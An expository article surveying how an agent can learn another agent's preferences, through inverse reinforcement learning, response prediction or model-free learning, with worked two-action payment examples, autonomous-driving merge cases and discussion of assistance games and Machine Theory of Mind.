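# Learning a counterpart's preferences: inferring its reward, predicting its responses, or learning without a model of it

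## Acting with a counterpart whose reward is unknown

An agent's best action often depends on what another agent will do, which depends in turn on what that other agent wants. Negotiators, poker players, rangers on patrol for poachers and drivers at a junction all face this problem, usually without being told the other side's preferences. Several fields study it under different names: opponent modelling in research on games, inverse game theory in work that infers payoffs from observed play, and inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace this research back to the beginnings of game theory. They also found that earlier surveys, most of them confined to one application, cited largely different papers, which partly explains why the terminology is so inconsistent.

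### A car that must merge

A self-driving car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a human driver is approaching from behind in the left lane. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) simulates this scene (HRI is human-robot interaction). The car can move left in front of the driver and rely on the driver to slow down, or it can lose time by waiting for the driver to pass. The better choice depends on how the driver weighs a few seconds of progress against the risk of a collision, which no sensor measures. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reduces the other driver's priorities in a merge to a single number, the driver's altruism. Merging ahead is the better choice when that number is above 5/18, or about 0.28.

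The driver's path depends on what the car does, which causes trouble for a planner that predicts the path first and then plans around it. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) describes how planners that treat the predicted path as fixed tend to end up in the "frozen robot problem", where they don't move because they remain uncertain.

But the same dependence lets the car find out by drifting towards the lane line and watching what happens. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) works through such a merge. The car starts with its belief spread over aggressive, neutral and cooperative driver types. It makes a manoeuvre designed to draw a response, and at that point the aggressive type looks more likely. The driver then adjusts speed, and the car's belief shifts towards neutral and finally settles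 on cooperative. The car completes the merge with little control effort.

### Rewards, policies and responses

The *learner* is the agent trying to learn about another agent, the *counterpart*, whose reward it does not know. A *reward* function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for better outcomes. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a general form in which the number depends on a state, an action and the state that follows, and an agent's total is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. Economists use "utility" or "payoff" for much the same thing, and control engineers use "cost", which is reward with the sign reversed. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner can watch the counterpart act on its policy but never sees the counterpart's reward.

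A *probe* is an action, commitment or payment that the learner chooses at least partly to learn from the response. The drift towards the lane line is an example. Probes usually have a downside. For example, a car that drifts towards a driver who does not yield has to brake.

Much of the theory puts the two agents into a Stackelberg game, in which a *leader* commits to a strategy and a *follower* observes it and responds. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, make the learner the leader, and this is the usual choice, because the leader's move is what the follower reacts to and so the leader gets to pick the question. (Real merging is messier, as both drivers move all the time.)

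To get from responses back to a reward, the learner needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how the counterpart's reward produces its actions. The simplest is the *best response*: the counterpart takes the action with the highest reward, given what the learner has done. People do not behave so cleanly, and the common alternative is the *quantal response*, also called Boltzmann or logit choice. If the learner does a, the counterpart picks action b with probability

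P(b | a) = exp(λ R(a, b)) / Σ_b′ exp(λ R(a, b′))

where R is the counterpart's reward and the sum runs over all its actions. The *rationality parameter* λ sets how sharply choice favours the better action. At zero the counterpart picks at random, and as λ grows the formula approaches the best response. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, point out an equivalent reading, in which the counterpart always takes what looks best to it but perceives its payoffs with random noise of a particular shape. They also collect values from experiments with people: 7.6 in some, and between 4 and 16 in others, for rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantal response is still an assumption, and there are rivals to it in behavioural economics.

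### A two-action example

In an example simpler than the merge, adapted from *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the counterpart chooses between two actions, A and B. A is worth 0.2 more to it than B, and λ is 4, the low end of the human range. Since exp(4 × 0.2) is about 2.23, the counterpart picks A with probability 2.23 / 3.23, or about 69%.

The learner does not know that the counterpart's reward for A is 0.2 higher than for B, but it can add a payment to B. A payment of 0.1 lowers A's share to 60%, a payment of 0.2 makes the two actions equally likely, and a payment of 0.4 swaps the original proportions. A best-responding counterpart would instead choose A every time until the payment passed 0.2, and B every time after that. Both counterparts react only to the current payment. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption, which makes the problem much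 harder.

The learner also needs a reward of its own. Suppose it values B at 1 and A at 0, and pays p only when the counterpart takes B. Its average reward against the quantal counterpart, after the payment, is (1 − p) / (1 + exp(4(0.2 − p))). This is 0.31 with no payment and reaches a maximum of 0.42 at a payment of about 0.33, where the counterpart takes B about 63% of the time.

### Three ways to proceed

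*Reward inference* inverts the choice model. The learner sees A chosen 69% of the time, computes ln(0.69 / 0.31) / 4, and recovers the gap of 0.2. It can then predict the response to payments it has never offered, including the best one. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) applies this method to a car. It assumes that each of the other drivers maximises a reward with unknown parameters, under a quantal choice rule, and updates its estimates of the parameters as the drivers move. In sequential tasks, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning. The inference depends on the choice model, so a learner with the wrong λ will also get the gap wrong.

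*Response prediction* models the counterpart's choices without inferring its reward. The learner offers various payments, records how often the counterpart takes B at each, and fits a curve to the results. Albrecht and Stone describe "fictitious play", from 1951, as the archetype. In it, each player models the other simply by the frequencies of its past actions. Modern versions condition those frequencies on recent history or replace them with a neural network. The method doesn't assume that the counterpart is pursuing a reward, which helps if it follows habits or panics. However, there is no particular reason to expect the fitted curve to be right at payments far from those the learner has tried.

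In *model-free learning*, the learner tries payments, keeps a running average of its earnings at each, and moves towards the ones that earn most, without predicting what the counterpart will do. In the example, it would settle somewhere around 0.33 without representing a preference for A, or even a probability of A. Swamy and colleagues say the attraction is that the agent learns only what it needs to know about the world. The drawback is the amount of trial and error, which matters much more when an error is a collision than when it is a slightly generous payment.

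Reinforcement learning sorts methods into "model-based" and "model-free". Reward inference and response prediction both count as model-based because both build a model of the counterpart, but only reward inference builds one that contains a reward. Swamy and colleagues distinguish the two as "theory of mind" and "black-box" models. Albrecht and Stone list "utility reconstruction" as a subheading of "policy reconstruction", which is also reasonable, because a reward combined with a choice model predicts actions. Since the model-based category includes both approaches, a result that model-based methods beat model-free ones doesn't show whether modeling the reward helped. In the driving simulation, the learner with a reward model merged in front of the other car, while the ordinary black-box learners waited to go behind it.

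### Three yardsticks, and why they disagree

*Error in the inferred reward* compares the learner's estimate with the counterpart's true reward. Adding the same constant to the rewards for A and B doesn't change the counterpart's choices (the original and shifted rewards are strategically equivalent), so a sensible measure ignores such shifts. Zhang and colleagues count a reward as learned to precision ε when every entry is within ε of the truth after the best such shift. In the two-action example, the error depends only on the gap between the rewards for A and B.

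Even so, the numerical distance between two rewards can be a poor guide to how differently they rank policies. Skalse and colleagues note that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can move it far from the original without changing the ranking, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite order. They therefore standardise both rewards before measuring the distance, which removes differences in shift and scale that do not affect the ranking. They prove that the resulting distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that both bounds matter because, without the lower one, two rewards could be far apart even though optimising one in place of the other would lose little reward.

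*Error in predicted responses* measures how far predicted behaviour is from actual behaviour, for instance as a difference in probabilities or as cross entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what happened. The error depends on which probes the comparison covers, because a model can predict responses perfectly at the payments in the data but very badly at others.

*Decision loss* is how much worse the learner does by acting on its estimate instead of the truth. Wang and colleagues analyse a version of it for merging, the difference in planning cost between their controller and the same controller given the driver's true characteristic. They prove a bound on this difference in terms of the remaining uncertainty and the numerical solver's error. Decision loss is the only one of these measures that applies to every approach, because model-free learners do not predict responses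 and response predictors do not infer a reward.

The two-action example is enough to distinguish them. Here the learner estimates the gap, then chooses the payment that would be best if the estimate were right.

| Counterpart | Estimated gap (true gap 0.2) | Error in inferred reward | Error in predicted share of A, no payment | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.19 | 0.01 | none | about 0.80 |
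| Best response | 0.30 | 0.10 | none | about 0.10 |
| Quantal, λ = 4 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1 point | under 0.001 |
| Quantal, λ = 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8 points | about 0.005 |

Against a best responder, the learner that believes the gap is 0.19 offers just over 0.19, gets A every time and loses everything it could have earned. The learner with ten times the error overpays by 0.1 but gets B every time. Both learners perfectly predict behaviour without payments. Against the quantal counterpart, offering slightly too little no longer causes a sudden loss, and even the larger error barely reduces the learner's earnings.

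In merging, the right choice also changes abruptly at a threshold, when the other driver's altruism is 0.28. A car that estimates a driver's altruism at 0.25 when it is really 0.30 therefore makes the wrong choice, while one that estimates it at 0.4 when it is really 0.9 still makes the right one.

A model that predicts a counterpart less accurately can still lead to better decisions, and this has been observed with human data. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) studied a defender who must guard targets against an attacker with unknown preferences. It compared a model of the attacker trained for accuracy with one trained directly for the defender's payoff. On attacks recorded from human subjects, the payoff-trained model had 2 to 20% worse cross entropy but earned the defender more, clearly so with 24 targets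 and at the border of statistical significance with 8. Simulations suggested that this was because its errors were small on the targets that mattered to the defender and large on the rest. With enough simulated data the accuracy-trained model caught up, as expected, since a perfect model causes no decision loss if the planner is good. Accuracy and payoff can rank models differently when the models are imperfect, as they are in practice. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) had already set out to explain why accurate prediction of an adversary was not enough to find the defender's best strategy.

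The most extreme demonstration that a model can predict well and still lead to poor decisions comes from a task with no counterpart. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) took a neural network that predicts the motion of a pole balanced on a cart and deliberately altered its last layer to make the controller fail. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's predictive score slightly improved. Because the change was deliberate, the result shows that this can happen but not that it is typical. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes how it can also happen without interference: an agent that optimises against a model may seek out the few states where the model is wrong. Similarly, a learner that picks the payment with the best predicted result is prone to pick one that its model overrates.

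### Sample cost

*Sample complexity* is the number of observed responses, or rounds of interaction, that a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. It depends on whether the learner wants to know the reward or only to choose a good payment. Suppose the learner knows that λ is 4 and watches the counterpart choose without payments. The standard error of its estimated gap is then about 0.54 divided by the square root of the number of observations. Reducing that error to 0.01, to know the reward precisely, takes about 2,900 observations. Choosing a good payment takes only about 30, because they reduce the error to 0.1, and an error of that size causes a decision loss of 0.005 (see the table).

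Studies also differ in what they count. Swamy and colleagues count training samples, some of which a car could gather by watching other people drive, whereas Zhang and colleagues count rounds of play in which the learner offers payments. Counting the total payment instead would make little difference in their setting, because they show that the smallest total payment and the smallest number of rounds are equal up to constant factors.

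## Inferring the counterpart's reward from its behaviour

The main attraction of inferring a reward is that a few numbers can summarise a great deal of behaviour and still be used to predict what the counterpart will do in new situations. For example, a record of the routes a taxi driver took last month doesn't reveal much about how the driver would reach an address that isn't in it. An estimate of how much the driver dislikes slow streets, extra miles and sharp left turns is more useful, because those dislikes apply to any trip.

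### From Ng and Russell to inverse planning

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of finding the reward that an agent maximises, given its behaviour and assuming that the behaviour is optimal. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A small change to the environment can make a policy useless, but anyone who has the reward can work out a new policy. They also found that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour; a reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits all behaviour. To choose among these rewards, they used linear programming to find the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

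Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward function. Their method allowed for mistakes by the observed agent and let the learner use prior knowledge. They meant it to apply to opponents as well as teachers, and suggested that a poker program could play better against people by learning how they value money and which hands they favour.

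A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a probabilistic model differently. They chose the distribution over behaviour that matches what the learner has observed on average and adds no further preferences. A later refinement, maximum causal entropy, handles chance events better because it lets each action depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of the problem.

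Cognitive scientists use much the same mathematics to explain how people understand each other. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, inferred an agent's goal from its movements and used the goal to predict what it would do when the constraints around it changed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea on people, who watched animated figures move through simple mazes. Participants judged each figure's goal, during the movement and afterwards, and in a third experiment they predicted its next moves. Baker and colleagues concluded that people's inferences were approximately rational, at least in mazes. This doesn't show that people read one another correctly, but it matters to a learner whose counterpart is a person, because that person is probably drawing conclusions about the learner too.

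### From choices to a reward

The usual first step is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … = θ·φ

Each feature φ measures something the counterpart might care about, and its weight θ represents how much the counterpart cares about it. For the simulated driver in the merging scene, Swamy and colleagues used features for closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, accelerating or turning too sharply, and leaving the road. With a weight for each feature, the learner can compute a reward for every combination of positions and speeds, including the many that never occur in the data. The modeller chooses the features, and no setting of the weights can make up for a missing feature.

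The second step is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions given a candidate set of weights. In a one-off choice this is the quantal response formula. In a sequential task an action also affects what the counterpart can do later, so Ramachandran and Amir put Q*(s, b) in place of the immediate reward. This is the total discounted reward that the counterpart would collect by taking action b in state s and acting optimally from then on:

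P(b | s, θ) ∝ exp(λ Q*(s, b; θ))

These methods multiply together the probabilities of all the observed actions. This is valid only if the counterpart follows one fixed policy throughout, without learning or adjusting to what it has seen.

Ziebart and colleagues instead assign probability to whole paths, in proportion to exp(θ·f), where f is the sum of the features along the path. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that branches off alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The path model gives each route a third.

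The third step is to find the weights. A learner that wants a single estimate looks for the weights that make the observed behaviour most likely. In the path model this comes down to comparing totals: if real drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, raise the weight on motorway miles, and repeat until the totals agree. A learner that wants to keep track of its uncertainty uses Bayes' rule,

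P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

where the prior P(θ) might, for instance, favour rewards that are near zero in most states. The Bayesian version costs more computation. Every candidate reward requires a new Q*, which means solving the counterpart's whole planning problem again, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* puts the number of repetitions in the thousands for the standard method.

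In the two-action example, the only unknown is the gap g between the counterpart's rewards for A and B. The learner knows that λ is 4, watches 100 choices without payments, and sees A 69 times. A gap of g gives A a probability of p(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4g)), so the likelihood of any particular sequence with 69 As is

L(g) = p(g)^69 × (1 − p(g))^31

The likelihood is highest where p(g) = 0.69, which gives g = ln(0.69/0.31)/4 = 0.20. The observed choices are about 1,600 times as likely under a gap of 0.2 as under indifference, but only six times as likely as under a gap of 0.1 and five times as likely as under a gap of 0.3. A learner that initially assigned equal probability to gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would now assign them 12%, 73% and 15%.

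The learner now considers a payment of 0.25 on B. It estimates that the counterpart prefers A by 0.20, so the payment would make the counterpart prefer B by 0.05, and the predicted share of B is 1 / (1 + exp(−4 × 0.05)), or about 55%. If the estimated gap were one standard error larger or smaller, the prediction would be roughly 50% or 60%. This prediction is usable even though the data contain no payments. A table of response frequencies built from the same 100 choices would have no entry for a payment of 0.25.

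The extrapolation relies on the choice model and on the assumption that the counterpart values a payment as much as an equal amount of its own reward. If λ were 8, the same 69 choices would imply a gap of only 0.10, and the payment would attract B about 77% of the time. Choices made without payments can't distinguish these cases.

The taxi data show how well extrapolation works with real people. Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments, and described routes by 22 features such as road type, speed and kind of turn. They assumed the weights on these features are the same whatever the destination, so they could learn one set from trips to many places. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. Given the start and the destination, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance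 with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a route planner that minimised estimated travel time. The model matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the planner.

The learned weights carry over to trips outside the training data, but they improve only modestly on the assumption that drivers want to arrive quickly. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic, and a driver going in circles is hard to describe as maximising a reward. The other learned models in the comparison also inferred rewards or costs, so the study doesn't show whether a model that predicted turns without inferring either would have done worse.

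### Planning against the predicted response

Once the learner has a reward for the counterpart, it can predict the counterpart's response to each of its own plans and choose the plan that works out best. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes this as one optimisation inside another. With u_L for the learner's plan and u_C for the counterpart's, and R_L and R_C for their total rewards, the counterpart's best response is

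u_C*(u_L) = argmax over u_C of R_C(u_L, u_C; θ)

and the learner's plan is

u_L* = argmax over u_L of R_L(u_L, u_C*(u_L))

The learner's plan appears inside the counterpart's problem, so changing one changes the other. The learner takes the first action in its plan, observes what the counterpart does, and plans again. The payment example has the same structure, with a quantal response nested inside the choice of payment.

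*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applied the scheme to driving, using a driver reward learned by IRL. The resulting car merges in front of people to slow them down, and blocks two lanes to move them into a third. At an intersection it backs up slightly so that the human driver goes first. These manoeuvres come out of the optimisation because the predicted driver responds to them, and nobody programmed them as signals. Dragan reports that in a driving simulator, people's responses gave this car a significantly higher reward than a car that treated them as moving obstacles. The comparison shows the value of anticipating responses, which a car with a good black-box predictor could also do.

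The inner problem doesn't have to assume a perfect optimiser. In another of Dragan's examples, a robot hands a person an object, and the person grasps it in whatever way is comfortable at the time, even if that means twisting an arm later to put it down. A robot that models this short-sightedness can hold the object so that the comfortable grasp also works well for the rest of the task.

Uncertainty about the reward complicates the outer problem. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner that adopts the expert's reward, in order to do the expert's task for it, loses nothing by planning with the average reward under its posterior. This doesn't hold for a learner with its own reward. If a best-responding counterpart's gap is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average gap is 0.2, so a learner planning with the average offers just over 0.2 and predicts B every time. It gets B only half the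 time and earns about 0.40 on average. Offering just over 0.3 would get B in either case and earn about 0.70. The learner has to average over the counterpart's possible responses rather than its possible rewards, because a small difference in reward can produce a completely different response.

The other difficulty is computation. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) describes the nested problem as so demanding that each autonomous car considers its influence on only one human driver and treats all other traffic as fixed. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) still starts from the same pair of optimisations, and notes that existing methods assume the robot either knows the human's reward or can learn it from earlier data.

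### When the counterpart reasons about the learner

The inner optimisation assumes that the counterpart knows the learner's whole plan and responds to it. Swamy and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, since it amounts to the human reading the robot's mind. Real counterparts have to guess what the learner will do, and their guesses affect what their actions reveal about their reward.

In the payment example, suppose the counterpart must choose before it finds out whether the learner will pay 0.2 for B, and it puts the probability of payment at one half. The expected payment makes B worth 0.1 more to the counterpart. If it still chooses A 69% of the time, its preference for A before counting the payment must be 0.3. A learner that leaves the expected payment out of its choice model will infer 0.2, which is 0.1 too low.

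In a full treatment, each agent would model the other, including the other's model of it, and so on without end. Game theory stops this regress with an equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the other's. Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling people this way: computing equilibria is intractable, there are usually many of them when the agents' rewards differ, and people don't make everyday decisions like that. Her approximation stops the regress after one step by assuming that the person responds to the robot but doesn't try to influence it.

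Much of multi-agent IRL has assumed an equilibrium between agents who know each other's rewards. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023), Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath objected that strangers working together don't have this knowledge and form impressions of each other as they go. In their method, an outside observer tries to infer the rewards of a whole team. The observer starts with a few predefined reward profiles and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how strongly a teammate's behaviour would have suggested each profile at each step. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL on each agent separately, treating the agent as responding to a teammate with that mixture of profiles.

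They tested this on a simulated search-and-rescue task with two agents, a Medic and an Explorer, who had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. The agents had known rewards and produced 16 runs of 25 steps each. The experiment varied the observer's assumption about what each agent believed about its teammate. The mismatch in the table is the total difference in feature counts between the recovered and original behaviour. Rerunning the agents with their true rewards gives a mismatch of a little over 2.

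| Assumed belief about the teammate's reward | Medic's weight on evacuating (true value 0.63) | Explorer's weight on evacuating (true value 0.50) | Mismatch, Medic | Mismatch, Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the true reward | 0.25 | 0.76 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Always the opposite of the true reward | did not converge | did not converge | n/a | n/a |
| Updated over true, opposite and random | 0.26 | 0.17 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
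| Updated over random, task-only and social-only | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The inference failed in the second row because evacuation takes two agents. With an agent convinced that its teammate wanted the opposite of a rescue, none of the weights the algorithm tried reproduced the Medic's behaviour in the data, and the estimates kept fluctuating. In the last row, the true reward wasn't among the profiles, but the recovered behaviour was still close to the original.

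The paper describes the weights in the bottom two rows as very close to those in the top row, which is fair for the Medic but hard to reconcile with the Explorer's 0.17 and 0.76. Even an observer that assumed the correct beliefs gave the Medic's evacuations less than half their true weight. The method recovered behaviour much better than it recovered rewards, which weakens the case for using the rewards on a new task.

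In a further test, the simulated agents actually started out ignorant of each other's rewards and learned about them during the rescue. The mismatch was about 2.6 for each agent. All of the tests used artificial agents and no human data, and the agents' rewards were built from the same features that the observer used. According to the paper, success depended heavily on the initial set of profiles.

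### Assistance games

A counterpart that knows it is being watched may also want to help. Dragan points out that people who know a robot is learning from them will teach it, so they behave differently than they would alone. *Assistance games* model this by giving both agents the same reward and telling only one of them what it is.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set out the formalism. A human and an assistant act in a shared environment. At the start, chance draws the reward parameters θ from a known distribution, and only the human sees them. At each step t, in state s_t, the human takes action h_t and the assistant takes action a_t, and both receive R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ). They are jointly trying to maximise

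J = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ) ]

where γ is the discount factor. The human's policy depends on the state and θ. The assistant's policy can depend only on the state and the history of actions, so the assistant has to work out θ from what the human does. Fern and colleagues introduced these games in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a sequential task), and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

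The inference is still Bayesian, but the shared reward changes the choice model. Suppose a person prefers either A or B by 0.2, and the assistant has no idea which. The person chooses once, then the assistant chooses once, and both choices count towards the shared reward. With λ = 4, a person who ignores the assistant chooses their favourite 69% of the time, so an assistant that copies the choice is right equally often. If the person realises that the assistant will copy them, choosing the favourite is worth 0.4 more instead of 0.2, and the same formula gives 83%. A single choice is now stronger evidence, so an assistant that kept the old choice model would be less confident than it should be.

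The assistant doesn't need a separate instruction to learn about θ, either. Learning is worthwhile exactly when it leads to better actions later, and the joint return already includes the reward from those actions. The assistant also gains nothing by deceiving the human into approving of its work, because its return depends on the true reward, not the human's opinion.

If the human's policy is fixed and known, the assistant's problem reduces to a single-agent task in which part of the state, θ, is hidden. Such tasks are hard to solve. Most earlier work used small grids with about ten possible rewards or fewer, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals. The reduction also requires an accurate choice model, meaning a model of how people act on their goals. Finally, the assumption of a common reward excludes many of the counterparts a learner meets,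 such as a driver in the next lane who also wants to avoid a collision but would rather take the gap than give it up.

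## Predicting the counterpart's responses without a reward

Inferring a counterpart's reward requires a model of how it makes choices, and if that model is wrong, more data will not correct it. Predicting the counterpart's responses avoids this risk by modelling its actions directly, regardless of the reasons behind them.

Much everyday behaviour can be predicted without inferring a reward. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person stepping onto a pedestrian crossing. A driver can tell what will happen next without knowing where the person is headed, because people at crossings follow a routine. Working out the person's goals would take more effort and add little to the prediction.

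A counterpart's mistakes can be as regular as its routines. Suppose the counterpart in the payment example ignores every payment below 0.4, perhaps because small sums don't seem worth the bother, but otherwise behaves as before, with a gap of 0.2 and λ = 4. A learner that correctly infers the gap from choices without payments, and assumes the quantal response, offers 0.33 and expects B 63% of the time. It gets B 31% of the time and earns 0.21, less than the 0.31 it would earn by offering nothing. A learner that tallies how often the counterpart takes B at each payment finds the jump at 0.4 and earns 0.41 by offering that amount.

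No combination of gap and λ gives a share of B that stays flat and then jumps, so the reward learner keeps making wrong forecasts near the threshold however many choices it observes. Adding a threshold to its choice model could help, but someone has to think of adding it. A sufficiently flexible predictor can learn the jump without that addition. With enough data from the right situations, its only remaining error comes from the counterpart's own randomness, though getting that data is usually the hard part.

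### Fitting a predictor and planning with it

The learner first decides what the predictor takes as input, usually the recent history h and the learner's own action a. The predictor might be a table, a curve or a neural network. It has adjustable numbers w, and it outputs a probability q_w(b | h, a) for each action b that the counterpart could take. Fitting it means choosing w to minimise the cross entropy over past interactions,

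−Σ_t log q_w(b_t | h_t, a_t)

To act, the learner picks the action with the best predicted result:

a* = argmax over a of Σ_b q_w(b | h, a) R_L(a, b)

The learner evaluates a plan with several steps by simulating it. It predicts the counterpart's response, works out the resulting state, and repeats this from the new state until the plan ends. It then compares plans by their total reward. Evaluating q_w is much faster than solving the counterpart's own planning problem for every plan, which the reward learner had to do.

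A model that predicts the counterpart's responses has to take the learner's own action as an input. Fictitious play leaves that action out, so it can't represent a driver who slows down because the learner's car has moved over.

A predictor can be very simple. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model wrote a game-playing program that counts what its opponent did after each recent sequence of moves, for sequences of several lengths. The program predicts the most frequent next move and plays the move that beats it. It also keeps forecasts that assume the opponent is predicting the program's own moves, and checks which kind of forecast has been working best.

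Such tables need a lot of data because the program learns about each sequence of moves separately, and a game with three possible moves has 243 sequences of five moves. A neural network can apply what it learns from one history to similar ones, but its estimate of which histories are similar may be wrong.

### When the plan leaves the data

The payment example shows what goes wrong. The learner has seen 100 choices without payments, 31 of them B, and fits the curve

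P(B | p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βp)))

where p is the payment. Since p is zero throughout, β drops out of the likelihood. The data fix α at −0.80 and say nothing about β. For a payment of 0.25, the forecast share of B is 31% if β is 0, 55% if β is 4, and 77% if β is 8. A negative β, for a counterpart that takes offence at payments, would push it below 31%. All these curves fit the data equally well.

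The reward learner's forecast of 55% came from its assumptions, which amount to setting β to 4. If those assumptions are right, it gets a good forecast without extra work.

The predictor needs data on some choices made with payments. If the learner offers 0.4 a hundred times and sees B 69 times, then α + 0.4β is 0.80, and the learner can now estimate from data that β is 4. The forecast for 0.25 still relies on the assumed shape of the curve between payments of 0 and 0.4. The counterpart that ignores payments below 0.4 would produce the same data at 0 and at 0.4 as one that follows the curve, but the forecast for 0.25 would be wrong.

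In sequential tasks, errors can also compound, because the learner feeds its predictions back into its simulation. After one wrong prediction, the next starts from a state that the counterpart would not have reached, perhaps one unlike anything in the data. Let ε be the probability of an error at each step in familiar situations, and T the number of steps. If errors don't affect later steps, the expected number of wrong steps is εT. In the worst case, every step after the first error is wrong too. Since the first error is about equally likely to occur at any step when errors are rare, it leads to about T/2 wrong steps on average. The expected total is then about εT × T/2, which is of order εT².

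For a plan of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated errors cause an average of 0.1 wrong steps, and compounding errors cause 4.9. Doubling the plan's length raises these averages to 0.2 and 18.8. Compounding errors are the worst case, and they are familiar from imitation learning, where a copy of an expert's policy drifts away from the situations the expert demonstrated.

If a learner replans after every step, errors can compound only within one plan, because each simulation starts from the true state. Replanning doesn't help if that state is unlike those in the training data. For example, a car planning to merge needs to predict how other drivers will react as it nudges its way in, but recordings of drivers behind cars that keep to their lane contain few such reactions.

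Recorded data are easy and safe to collect, but they cover only the situations that someone else's behaviour produced. A learner can instead gather data while acting, by planning with its current predictor, observing the responses, adding them to the data and refitting. The predictor then improves in the situations that the learner's plans lead to. In imitation learning, asking the expert what to do in the situations that the imitator reaches can reduce the growth of errors to order εT, provided that the imitator can recover from a single mistake.

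Even so, a learner that always acts on its current predictor may never correct some of its errors. Suppose it begins with β at zero, so that payments look like a waste of money. It offers none, sees only choices made without payments, and never finds out that it was wrong. To discover the error, it has to try something that its predictor rates poorly.

### Watching many agents, then probing one

A predictor can use what it learned from earlier counterparts to predict a new one. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, the ToMnet, on many agents so that it could model a new one from a few observations. They wanted the network to learn its own description of agents, whereas earlier work had mostly described them by hand as imperfect planners.

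The ToMnet's "character" network turns each of the agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up. Its "mental state" network summarises the current episode so far, and its prediction network uses both summaries to forecast what the agent will do next. Training runs through one agent after another and adjusts the ToMnet's weights to improve its forecasts. The weights come to encode what the agents have in common, and the character vector encodes how the current agent differs.

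In the first experiment, each agent moved around a small grid at random, with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. In some populations, each agent nearly always took the same action, while in others the agents were much more erratic. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate network on each population and found that its forecasts came close to the optimal ones given by Bayes' rule. After an agent moves left once, the correct probability that it will do so again is about 96% in the most predictable population and 25% in the most erratic one. A network trained on predictable agents will therefore overestimate how likely an erratic agent is to repeat a move. A network trained on a mixture of populations learned to allow for both kinds of agent.

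Rabinowitz and colleagues also report that the ToMnet learned to infer the goals of agents that plan, and to account for agents' false beliefs. So a method that assumes no reward can still learn something like a reward when that helps prediction. However, the ToMnet only observed the agents, and each agent was alone in its environment.

*Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (2018) lets the observer interfere. Two learning processes run together. One fits a model of the counterpart by imitation, and this model condenses the counterpart's behaviour so far into a latent vector m, a short list of numbers that it uses to predict the next action. The other trains a probing policy by reinforcement learning. The probing reward is the squared change in the latent vector:

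r_t = ‖m_t − m_(t−1)‖²

The prober is rewarded when the counterpart does something that changes the summary, not for completing a task of its own. Blocking a path, for instance, could show how the counterpart deals with obstacles, which it might never reveal if left alone. The new behaviour is then added to the imitation model's data.

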